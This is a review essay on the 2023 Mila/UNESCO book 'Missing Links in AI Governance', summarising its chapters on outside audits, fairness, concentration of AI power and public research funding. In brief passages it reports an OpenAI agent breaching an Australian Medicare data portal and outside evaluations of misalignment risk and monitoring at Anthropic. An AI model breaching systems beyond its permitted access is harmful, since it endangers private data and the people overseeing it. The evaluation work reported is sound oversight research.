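# Missing Links in AI Governance: the 2023 book from Mila and UNESCO

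## How the book was made and who wrote it

*Missing Links in AI Governance* is an open-access collection of 18 chapters about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, published it in March 2023 with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Benjamin Prud'homme, Catherine Régis and four colleagues edited it. They wanted to know what the debate on governing AI had overlooked, and the 43 contributors gave rather different answers.

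### The two publishers and the UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In his foreword to the book, Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, calls it the first global standard in this area. Unlike a treaty, a UNESCO recommendation does not bind states. This one sets out values and principles, including human oversight, transparency and privacy, for governments to write into their own policies.

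Many AI ethics principles had already been published by then. In their chapter on the COVID-19 pandemic, Nathalie Voarino and Régis cite one inventory that listed 84 AI ethics documents in 2019 and another that listed 167 in 2020. Much of the book starts from the gap between such principles and their practical use, which they say has proved hard to close, partly because the principles are vague and partly because they conflict.

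Mila brings together more than 1,000 university researchers. Its founder is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Mila had worked on ethics, and with UNESCO, before the book. In 2018 it co-led the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, ten principles that more than 500 citizens helped draw up, and in 2020 it co-led a public consultation that fed into the UNESCO Recommendation. It also works closely with government in Canada. In *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*, Nichols (2026) reported in September 2026 that Canada had put Mila in charge of its work on open-source AI. The minister, Evan Solomon, described the federal backing as "in the tens of millions".

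The other piece of UN background is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030, from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. Each chapter opens with a broad list of the goals it bears on. All of the first eight chapters name goals 9 (industry and innovation), 10 (reduced inequalities) and 17 (partnerships), and the pandemic chapter names ten goals, including "Life Below Water". The lists reflect the book's connection to the UN but do little to distinguish one chapter from another.

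### From the open call to the launch

The project began in 2021, when Mila and UNESCO put out an open call for proposals on "blind spots" in AI as a technology, in AI as a sector, and in public policy and regulation. The term had changed to "missing links" by the time the book was published. Academics, civil society groups, artists and innovators could apply, and creative formats were welcome. Proposals were due by 2 May. The organisers planned to confirm their choices by 25 May and wanted finished texts by 1 September, at 5,000 to 7,000 words and in a style that people outside the field could follow. Contributors from outside academia could ask for up to 1,000 US dollars if they needed it.

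It is hard to judge how open the call was in practice, because the editors give neither the number of proposals nor their selection criteria. Some chapters came from people with ties to the project or to UNESCO. All three editors named on the cover also wrote for the book, and its coordinator, Amanda Leal de Lima Alves, co-wrote two chapters. The chapter on measuring progress on the SDGs is by three contributors who direct, run or advise a research centre in Slovenia that operates under UNESCO's auspices. Kate Crawford's chapter is reprinted from her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), and Yale University Press granted the rights on 23 November 2021, well after the call's deadline. None of this is improper, and edited collections often mix invited and submitted pieces, but the editors' description of the book as 18 "selected submissions from a global open call" fits some chapters better than others.

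Before the book came out, its makers took it to the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, held in Addis Ababa from 28 November to 2 December (Diplo, *Internet Governance Forum 2022*, 2022). Five organisers from Mila and UNESCO proposed a 60-minute round table. Their proposal, *IGF 2022 WS #404 Missing Links in AI Governance* (Internet Governance Forum, 2022), listed publicising the book as one of three expected outcomes. The policy questions were about women and minorities, and the organisers complained that AI governance still left out the Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). Yet they listed no speaker from an organisation based there, only Régis and Golnoosh Farnadi from Mila and Prateek Sibal from UNESCO.

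Quebec provided part of the funding through its ministry of international relations and its research fund, the Fonds de recherche du Québec. In Mila's press release for the launch (Mila, 2023), Michel Bonsaint, Quebec's representative in Canada's delegation to UNESCO, said the book would help promote Quebec's expertise to the agency's member states and spoke of AI's strategic value for the province's economy and international influence.

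The launch took place at Mila on 20 March 2023. After speeches from UNESCO and the Quebec government, Bengio and Crawford held a public conversation about what AI could do for science, especially in health care and the environment, and about the biases of existing systems and the case for regulating them. In his chapter of the book, Bengio, who builds the technology himself, asks governments to steer it towards social needs. Crawford uses hers to attack the way the field gathers its data. The launch came less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI policy had moved from specialist meetings to the front pages.

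### Editors and contributors

The cover names three editors. Prud'homme is a lawyer who at the time directed AI for Humanity, Mila's programme on the social side of AI. Régis is a professor of law at the Université de Montréal, and Farnadi is a computer scientist who works on fairness in algorithms. The credits inside also name Vanessa Dreier, Charline d'Oultremont and Sasha Rubel. Rubel led the project for UNESCO when it began, and the credits list her with the year 2021.

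The contributors have varied backgrounds. The computer scientists include Bengio, Andrew Ng, Adji Bousso Dieng of Princeton and John Shawe-Taylor of University College London. Erik Brynjolfsson, of Stanford, is an economist. Régis, Valmaine Toki and Andelka M. Phillips are legal scholars. Joy Buolamwini and Sasha Costanza-Chock come from the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group that Buolamwini founded. Branka Marijan and Wanda Muñoz work for international rules on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Lord Clement-Jones sits in the House of Lords, where he chaired the select committee on AI.

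Several contributors who criticise the industry also held posts in it. The book lists Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Dieng as a research scientist at Google AI and an assistant professor at Princeton. Ng runs two AI companies. These posts do not discredit what they write. Dieng, for example, names Google among the firms that pull the field in the wrong direction.

The chapters stand in this order:

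| Page | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Raji, Costanza-Chock, Buolamwini | Audits of AI systems by people with no contract with the maker |
| 27 | Farnadi, Leal de Lima Alves, Salganik | Ethics and fairness in the AI industry, from interviews with seven researchers |
| 51 | Dieng | The field's concentration on human-level AI and its harms |
| 65 | Brynjolfsson, Ng | How large AI systems can move decisions and power into few hands |
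| 89 | Voarino, Régis | Conflicts between ethical principles during the pandemic |
| 111 | Crawford | How the AI field collects and uses data |
| 133 | Bengio, Cohen, Prud'homme, Leal de Lima Alves, Oder | Public support for socially beneficial AI |
| 149 | Shawe-Taylor, Miodovnik, Orlic | AI as a way to measure progress on the SDGs |
| 159 | Letouzé, Oliver, Lepri, Vinck | AI for development and democracy |
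| 191 | Clement-Jones | The British parliament's influence on national AI strategy |
| 209 | Toki, Phillips | AI and Indigenous rights |
| 229 | Horner | LGBTI people in the design and use of AI |
| 247 | Ubalijoro, Poisson, Curran, Baek, Sabet-Kassouf, Teng | Inclusive innovation |
| 269 | Png | Participation of the Global South and civil society in governance |
| 293 | Riezebos, Gelissen, Saxena | Democratic ways of making AI policy |
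| 313 | Mishra, Shefet, Duraiappah | Ownership of data on how students learn |
| 327 | Marijan, Muñoz | Autonomous weapons and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or recordings of people that look or sound real) |
| 349 | Noiseau | A feminist ethics of care for AI |

### What sort of document it is

The legal notice in UNESCO and Mila's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023) attributes the opinions to the authors alone, not to either organisation. A Creative Commons licence lets readers copy, share and adapt the book as long as they credit it and release adaptations under the same terms. Anyone who translates or adapts it must also state that the result is not an official publication of UNESCO or Mila. The catalogue entry gives a length of 362 pages and lists an English and a French edition.

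The book has no concluding chapter or joint list of recommendations, only a two-page introduction that sorts the chapters by theme. The editors say that they meant to create a space for "opposing, novel and nuanced views", so the lack of a conclusion may well be deliberate. But many authors end with their own proposals (Raji and her co-authors have seven, and so do Bengio and his), and policymakers have to work out for themselves which of these are compatible and which should come first.

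In the introduction, the editors credit Mbayo, alongside Marie-Therese Png, for work on bringing diverse voices into AI governance, including those of the Global South. But no chapter by Mbayo appears in the book's contents list or in the chapter list that the news site AIhub published in *Missing links in AI governance* (2023). The editors credit 19 contributions in total. Most likely, a chapter dropped out late and nobody corrected the introduction, which is a pity given the chapter's apparent subject.

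Much of the writing is older than the book's 2023 publication date suggests. Clement-Jones refers to a British AI strategy that he expected in autumn 2021. Dieng, and Brynjolfsson and Ng, use GPT-3 as their example of an advanced language model. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and several generations of far more capable models have followed. Some reference lists run to the middle of 2022, so authors did revise, but on the whole the book dates from before ChatGPT. Its descriptions of what AI can do are therefore out of date. Its claims about who owns AI systems and who gets to question them depend less on which models existed at the time, so it is fairer to test those claims against what has happened since.

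### Reception

The book seems to have drawn little public comment for a volume that two prominent institutions addressed to policymakers. The trade press carried notices, such as IT World Canada's *The urgent need for better governance of artificial intelligence* and Canadian Manufacturing's *Mila and UNESCO emphasize the need for better artificial intelligence governance*, which largely repeat the press release. AIhub's piece is also an announcement. The UN Innovation Network lists UNESCO's *Missing Links in AI Governance* in its library, and the Slovenian centre presented its own chapter in IRCAI's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023). No independent review of the whole book has come to light, nor has any law or government strategy that credits it. Individual chapters may have had readers who left no public record, and a book of 18 separate pieces is awkward to review or cite as a whole.

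Several people who worked on the book have since taken on other roles in AI research and policy. Prud'homme is now Mila's vice-president for policy, safety and global affairs, and Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme* lists expert roles with the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. He also worked on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain. Bengio chairs that report, and its first edition also names two other contributors to the book, Deborah Raji and Nuria Oliver. Régis became co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme in December 2024, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024). Farnadi has moved to McGill University, where she runs a laboratory on equity in algorithms, and according to Mila's *Golnoosh Farnadi* she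 is also a visiting researcher at Google. Bengio now leads the science at LawZero, a nonprofit that grew out of Mila and tries to build AI systems that are safe by design.

Some of the people listed went on to advise governments directly, and several took up the safety of the most advanced systems, a subject Dieng had counted among the field's distractions. The book probably deserves little credit for these appointments, since most of these people were already well placed in 2021.

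Two positions recur in the book. One is that governments and independent outsiders must check and limit the companies that build AI. The other is that governments should decide which uses of AI to fund and which to forbid.

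## Checking and limiting the power of AI companies

The case for checking AI companies rests mainly on three chapters of the book, which Prud'homme and colleagues edited. Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini want outsiders to examine AI systems. Farnadi, Leal de Lima Alves and Salganik ask why the industry's own work on ethics falls short. Brynjolfsson and Ng worry that a system may work very well and still leave too few people making the decisions, a problem an audit could easily miss.

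### Audits by outsiders

Raji and her co-authors define an AI audit as an evaluation of a system against specific criteria, ending in findings and recommendations. They sort audits by who does them. First-party auditors are employees of the company that built the system. Second-party auditors work with the company under contract, as consultants or research partners. Third-party auditors have no contract with it, and may be journalists, academics, campaign groups, law firms or regulators. Insiders can see the code and the data, but they rarely publish bad news, and contractors have usually signed non-disclosure agreements. Third-party auditors are free to publish what they find, though they often have only the access a customer has.

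Insiders also depend on their employer's willingness to keep them on. The chapter's first-party examples include Twitter's ethics team under Rumman Chowdhury. Twitter laid off Chowdhury and nearly all of her team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company and four months before the book came out.

The best evidence that outside audits change conduct comes from two of the authors' own studies. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first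 audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% and 22% of these women. The comparison makes it hard to argue that the whole industry was improving anyway, although this was not an experiment.

The chapter also credits this work for the decisions by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to the police. But the companies announced those decisions in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were probably one cause among several.

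The journalists' record is mixed too. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, showed that Facebook let employers and landlords target adverts in discriminatory ways. Facebook paid a $5 million settlement and changed its system, but another newsroom, The Markup, later found that the problem continued. The vendor of a criminal-risk score responded to ProPublica's report on the score's racial bias by defending its product. The chapter lists successes but doesn't count the audits that changed nothing, so it shows that outsiders can force a change but not how often they do.

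### The seven proposals and what exists now

Raji and her co-authors want governments to make such audits easier and harder to ignore. They make seven proposals:

1. **Access and protection.** Vetted auditors would get data from companies, and computer-misuse laws would exempt journalists and academics. Auditors in the United States told the Algorithmic Justice League that they feared prosecution for breaching a product's terms of service.
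2. **Accreditation.** A recognised body would check auditors' competence and independence. The League found 65 organisations offering AI audits in 2021, and nothing stopped any of them from using the word.
3. **Standards.** These would cover how companies build a system as well as how it performs. A face-recognition product can score well in the US government's accuracy test even if its maker collected the faces without consent.
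4. **Incident tracking.** Makers and operators would have to provide a way to report harm, and the UN would maintain an international database.
5. **Notice of use.** A public housing authority may have to reveal, under records law, that software screens its tenants. A private landlord need not tell anyone, so rejected tenants don't know what to contest and auditors don't know where to look.
6. **Attention to harm, beyond bias.** Equal error rates are little comfort to a tenant whom a faulty face scanner has locked out at night.
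7. **Consequences.** Companies would have to publish the key results of audits, plan repairs and compensate people they had harmed.

The authors warn that if industry gains control of accreditation, it could shut out independent researchers and the civil society groups closest to the people at risk. They ask for transparency and safeguards but don't settle who should run the scheme. This matters more because their first proposal gives data to accredited auditors, so whoever accredits them decides who gets access. ProPublica's reporters, for example, had no accreditation in 2016. It would be safer to reserve privileged access for accredited auditors and extend legal protection to everyone who does this work in good faith.

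The European Union has since tried a version of the first proposal in its Digital Services Act. The chapter, written before the Act was finished, criticized it for relying on "independent auditors" who were consultants paid by the audited company, and for giving data access only to academics and regulators. The final Act kept the paid auditors. It also lets national regulators vet researchers, who can then request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, under a procedure that took effect in October 2025. Non-profits that do research can qualify, but journalists have no such right as journalists. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers' access rights therefore have some force, but they concern the risks that platforms create and don't let anyone examine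 a recruitment program or a laboratory's unpublished tests of its own models.

Outside scrutiny of the most advanced models still depends largely on the company's agreement. In early 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates these models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

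A later case shows how much an auditor's access to internal evidence matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend) as low. It includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

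Anthropic did not use its power to veto or cut that review, and it then gave METR more access. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, Nihon Jiji Shimbun, that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential material. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its overall conclusions, but outside readers cannot see most of the reasons for them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic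 risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

People in the field call METR a third-party evaluator. It looks closer to a second party by the book's definition, because it works on terms agreed with the company it evaluates. But it is more outspoken than Raji and her co-authors expect second parties to be. The terms on which an evaluator can publish may matter more than whether it has a contract.

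The call for standards faces a different problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could verify. She fears that talk of "auditing" is premature. Wright (2022), summarising a survey of auditors by Raji and her co-authors, likewise reports agreement on aims but doubt about putting them into practice. The chapter treats clear standards as a precondition for meaningful audits, but its authors' own audit of gender-guessing software had no official standard behind it, and it helped create the expectation that such software should work equally well for everyone. For newer risks, exploratory audits may have to come before standards again.

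Incident reporting has advanced further, at least in law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 places a similar duty on the largest developers. Neither law creates the public, international database described in the chapter, and reports can still arrive late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of it only in September.

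### Who decides what is fair

An audit for bias needs a definition of fairness, but Farnadi, Leal de Lima Alves and Salganik found that the industry has not agreed on one. They interviewed seven researchers and executives chosen for their shared commitment to ethics in AI, so the chapter presents informed criticism rather than a survey of the industry. It describes gaps in definitions of fairness, in the diversity of the people who build AI, and in binding ethical standards.

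Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. ProPublica investigated it and found that, among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that it was unbiased by the company's own measures, because a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

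Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so by these two measures it treats the groups alike. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The tool flags 30 of them, and since those 30 are 60% of its flags, it also flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, only 20 people reoffend. The tool flags 12 of them and 8 of the 80 who do not, or 10%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

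Better programming would not remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are equal across groups but *p* differs, the rates of wrongful flags must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in 2017 in connection with COMPAS. One could lower the first group's rate of wrongful flags to 10% and keep *v* at 60%, but then the tool would catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders, against 60% in the second. One could also let a flag indicate different odds of reoffending in each group. Each option is unfair to someone. The value of *p* is also open to dispute, because the data record new arrests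 or charges, which depend partly on where the police look.

Farnadi and her co-authors say the problem is a lack of fairness definitions, though they also cite a count of 21 by 2018. The COMPAS dispute suggests that the problem is instead a lack of legitimate ways to choose among them. The company behind COMPAS had chosen a definition for everyone, which supports the authors' larger complaint about self-regulation.

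The interviewees explain well how that complaint applies inside companies. Chowdhury describes "moral outsourcing", in which engineers build a model and expect an ethics team to repair it. She also thinks that auditing one algorithm can be too narrow, since a person using Twitter encounters many at once. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, says that companies recruit people from under-represented groups but give them little say, so many leave. Arisa Ema, of the University of Tokyo, says that strict ethics requirements are easier for large companies to meet than for start-ups, and may protect the firms they were meant to restrain.

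The chapter's remedies are broader participation in regulation, public education about AI, and more control for people over their data. These are less precise than the seven audit proposals, and the interviewees disagree about regulation. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and British minister, wants an intergovernmental body that can ensure consequences for companies and governments that misuse AI. Chowdhury doubts that one set of laws could govern all uses of algorithms and still leave room for people's different ideas of fairness. Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer, proposes a compromise, with international human rights law as a minimum and other rules built on top. Her approach seems the most workable of the three, but it would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, because equal treatment is a human right and both sides claimed to provide it.

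### When decisions move to a few owners

Brynjolfsson and Ng begin with the limits of the human mind. Nobody can follow more than a tiny part of an economy, so firms divide decisions among their staff and markets divide them among firms. The second premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is dispersed and often local. A planner may know that many lorries return empty, but it takes someone on the spot to know which lorry is empty today. Decisions therefore had to stay close to the knowledge. Chile tried in the early 1970s to steer its economy from a mainframe in Santiago with telex links to factories, and abandoned the project in 1973. (A military coup ended it, so it is weak evidence about whether central planning by computer could work.)

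AI loosens both limits. Sensors and networks carry local knowledge to the centre, and machines can use it to make thousands of decisions a second. The authors suspect that Walmart's database in Arkansas has better figures on yesterday's peppermint ice cream sales in a given neighbourhood than a typical grocer there has.

The last step concerns ownership. According to an established theory of the firm by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, it is efficient for the people who make the most important decisions to own the assets involved, because ownership lets them claim a share of the value they create. Brynjolfsson extended the theory in 1994. If the vital knowledge moves from a shopkeeper's head into a database, it can become efficient for the owner of the database to own the shop as well, which replaces a deal between two firms with an instruction inside one. The authors add that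 AI products improve with use, because more users supply more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. A small lead can therefore grow into dominance.

The step about ownership is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. A grocer who can rent a good forecasting model may not need to sell the shop. Whether this works depends on how many suppliers offer such models and whether the grocer can get the data.

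Brynjolfsson and Ng also concede that AI did not cause most of the recent concentration in the American economy. They blame economies of scale in software, networks that become more valuable as they grow, deregulation and weaker antitrust enforcement. Their figures (five companies worth over a trillion dollars, and the top five making up a record 22% of the S&P 500) show concentration, but they don't show that AI centralises decisions.

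Events since then support parts of the warning. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. One would expect numbers like these if machines took over decisions and their owners took the proceeds. But other forces also push down labour's share, and Anthropic is an ambiguous example because it was founded in 2021 and reached that size in five years, which shows that the market was still open to newcomers.

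Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that data and scale give the leading AI company an unassailable advantage. From benchmark scores on 3 December 2026, he calculated that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the leader's advantage were unassailable, these gaps should be much wider. But a free model does not come with Walmart's sales records or the computers to run it for millions of customers, and its maker can stop releasing new versions. Raschka's figures are therefore strong evidence against a monopoly on AI models, but weaker evidence about who will own the systems that use them to make decisions, which was the authors'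 main concern.

Brynjolfsson and Ng offer technological, economic and political remedies, and are frank about their faults. Engineers could make systems interoperable, share data and trained models more widely, and design AI to assist human decisions. Dominant firms would resist, as American mobile carriers did when customers wanted to keep their numbers. More fundamentally, Brynjolfsson and Ng doubt that technical fixes can spread out decision-making itself. Blockchain's designers meant it to remove central gatekeepers, but at one point four miners in China may have controlled more than half of all bitcoin mining.

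Governments could also pay for broad education, regulate dominant firms as they do electricity companies, or tax digital advertising at rates that rise with a company's revenue. If centralised decisions are better, such measures could make a country poorer. In that case the authors would consider a basic income, which leaves the machines in place and gives everyone some spending power. But people whose work the machines' owners no longer need have little bargaining power, and the owners might rewrite the rules.

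That leaves democracy, which gives people a vote whether or not they are economically useful. The authors call it the ultimate counterweight, but they admit that the same AI systems can help politicians draw favourable electoral districts and target voters, and that the largest systems operate across borders. Their argument therefore relies on an institution they expect concentrated wealth to weaken. It is hard to see a better option, but the timing is important because limits on corporate power are easier to pass before the companies can block them.

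### Whose data it is

Data sharing also brings this position into conflict with itself. Kate Crawford argues in her chapter that the AI field has come to treat whatever it can collect as raw material. She opens with police mugshots in a US government collection for testing face recognition. The people in them never agreed to that use and have no say in it, and most of them probably don't know about it. For Crawford, the harm starts when the data is taken, before any system makes a biased prediction. Brynjolfsson and Ng point out that data is cheap to copy and want more companies to have it. That would help competition, but in the mugshot case it would also lead more firms to repeat the original wrong.

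Consent is the obvious way to reconcile the two, and Chowdhury proposes a flexible form of it. People would own their data and choose how much to take part, instead of having to accept everything or leave. This works better for an adult choosing an app than for pupils, whose ownership of data on how they learn is discussed by Mishra, Shefet and Duraiappah. Children rarely choose their school's software, and a pupil who refuses it may miss the lesson. Individual consent also doesn't address the claims of groups, such as Indigenous peoples, to collective authority over data about them. To protect pupils, rules would have to bind the school and its supplier before the software reaches the classroom.

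## What AI should be built for, and what should be forbidden

The book's other recurring position is about what AI should be used for. Several contributors to the collection, edited by Prud'homme and colleagues, think the AI field works on the wrong problems and that public money should help correct this. Marijan and Muñoz name uses of AI they think governments should outlaw.

### The attention skew

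Adji Bousso Dieng uses the term "attention skew" to describe the AI field's concentration on human-level AI and its harms. One community tries to build systems at least as intelligent as people, and another studies the damage that such systems do or might do. Dieng considers the work on harms necessary, but thinks it also keeps human-level AI at the centre of discussion. She blames the skew on business incentives and press coverage of machines that beat champions at chess and Go.

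She mainly criticizes an approach she calls task modeling. Researchers choose a task, such as describing images. They collect a large amount of relevant data, often from the internet, and train a model on it. Then they test the model on that task by paying people to judge its output or by comparing its score with those of rival systems.

Dieng criticises every step in the sequence. She says researchers seldom ask whether a task should be done at all, and cites published methods for judging trustworthiness from faces and for reconstructing a face from a voice. Data from the internet includes photographs that people never agreed to share and hostile language about Muslims, but very little text in African languages. The models are expensive, and nobody can fully explain or control what they do. They also tend to memorise rare examples, which particularly endangers the privacy of under-represented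 people. She has no separate section on testing, but she wants evaluators to check for fairness and privacy, which implies that a harmful model can pass today if it does its task well.

She adds that some important problems aren't tasks. A doctor may need to know why a treatment works, and a model that predicts well may not provide the answer. Data is also harder to get, because far fewer people can label an X-ray than a picture of a dog.

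Dieng instead proposes free computing resources, curated open datasets, and grants for methods that need less data and computing power. She wants more researchers to adopt probabilistic machine learning, which builds existing knowledge into a model and expresses how uncertain its conclusions are. Suppose doctors expect 30% of patients to respond to a new drug, and give that expectation the weight of ten earlier patients, three of whom responded. In a small trial, four out of five patients respond, or 80%. Combining the two gives (3 + 4)/(10 + 5), or 47%, with a 95% range of roughly 23% to 71%. The range is wide, so the doctors can see that they still know very little. But their starting expectation may be wrong. Some of these methods also become slow on large datasets. With a standard Gaussian process, one of the techniques Dieng recommends, computing time rises with the cube of the number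 of data points.

### Has human-level AI held back science?

Later results in mathematics and theoretical physics count against Dieng's claim about diverted effort. In July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, and reached a gold-medal score. General models have since proved major conjectures and solved research calculations in physics. Companies that Dieng names built these models as part of the pursuit she calls a distraction.

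Medicine is a harder test, because finding out whether a drug helps takes experiments on patients, whereas problems like these are well defined and have answers that experts can check. Dieng's own example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind built it while pursuing a mission to "solve intelligence", so the broader goal helped to pay for biology. But AlphaFold was a specialised system, and it learned from protein structures that biologists had measured and shared over decades, which is the sort of open, curated data Dieng wants. Medicine might be further ahead if the same money and talent had followed her priorities, but nobody can observe that outcome.

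None of this settles Dieng's claims about cost, control and who benefits. She cites a $100 million price for training a language model that Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2021. Even if a model can solve a physics problem correctly, that doesn't let a university in Dakar choose which languages the model learns or stop the supplier from withdrawing it. The case of OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal suggests that Dieng was right to worry about control.

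Her environmental evidence is weaker. She says that training one advanced language model emitted five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime, but that estimate also included an unusually compute-intensive automated search through many possible designs. Elsewhere in the book, Letouzé and his co-authors cite the same 2019 study for a figure about an eighth as large, equal to two years of an average American's emissions.

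### Paying for what markets neglect

While Dieng mostly wants researchers to work differently, Bengio, Cohen, Prud'homme, Leal de Lima Alves and Oder want governments to change what researchers and companies get paid to do. They argue that companies build what they can sell, and so neglect work with great social value but little commercial value.

Antibiotics are their main example. Resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, but a new antibiotic is a poor investment. Few patients carry a newly resistant strain at first, and doctors rightly keep new drugs in reserve to give bacteria less chance to adapt. Antibiotics also sell at low prices. By the time a strain has spread far enough to make a new drug profitable, a company starting from scratch may need another ten years to develop one.

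The authors compare this with the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by putting more cattle on shared land until the grass is gone. The comparison fits the overuse of existing antibiotics well. It fits the lack of new ones less well, because the inventor pays the costs and most of the benefit goes to other people.

They make seven recommendations. Governments would train people in everything from basic digital literacy to advanced research, and teach them to consider the social effects of what they build. Governments would also give independent researchers grants for socially useful algorithms that industry could adopt, and support centres of excellence, shared between countries where resources are scarce. They would fund promising work from the laboratory to the market, and measure its social and environmental returns as well as its economic ones. They would also help start-ups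 with social aims find partners in industry.

The last two recommendations address market failure most directly. Experts would identify neglected fields for governments to fund. For very large projects, independent international bodies would set the direction and write the procurement contracts. Companies that win public AI contracts would have to publish the datasets they produce, as far as privacy allows. The authors accept that governments may have to pay more as a result.

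These ideas are sensible, but they don't quite fit the antibiotics example. AI may make it cheaper to find an antibiotic, but the authors say the larger obstacle is that a company can't earn enough from one. New ways of paying for antibiotics would address that directly. Sweden, Germany and the United States were trying some, but the authors mention these only in a footnote. There is also a conflict of interest. Four of the five authors worked at Mila, which they present as a model research hub, and they advise governments to let centres of excellence help choose research fields and judge grant applications. A centre that also applies for the money shouldn't do either without strict rules on who steps aside.

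Bengio has since shifted his public priorities towards preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, through LawZero and the International AI Safety Report. In March 2023, the month of the book's launch, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### Measuring progress, or changing who has power

The two chapters on the SDGs give different reasons why the world is making too little progress toward them. Shawe-Taylor, Miodovnik and Orlic think investors lack trustworthy evidence of what their money achieves. The three want the UN, governments, companies and charities to build a common system for measuring and certifying results.

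Their best example is a sanitation project in rural Cambodia. A private foundation paid a charity in advance to help 1,600 villages end open defecation, and the American aid agency USAID promised to pay the foundation up to $10 million if it worked. USAID had paid $3.125 million for the first 500 villages, or $6,250 a village, the same rate as $10 million for all 1,600. The arrangement is admirably clear, but they describe no role for AI in it.

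AI is used where measurement is difficult. One project estimates water quality in lakes from satellite images, using a model trained on a smaller number of local water samples. To show who caused a change, the authors look to "digital twins", computer models of a place that researchers can use to test what would have happened otherwise, though they admit that these aren't ready. They also overstate the demand for such a system. They say that investors have committed $89 trillion to investments aimed at the SDGs, but that appears to be the total managed by all signatories to a set of responsible-investment principles, whatever the money is for.

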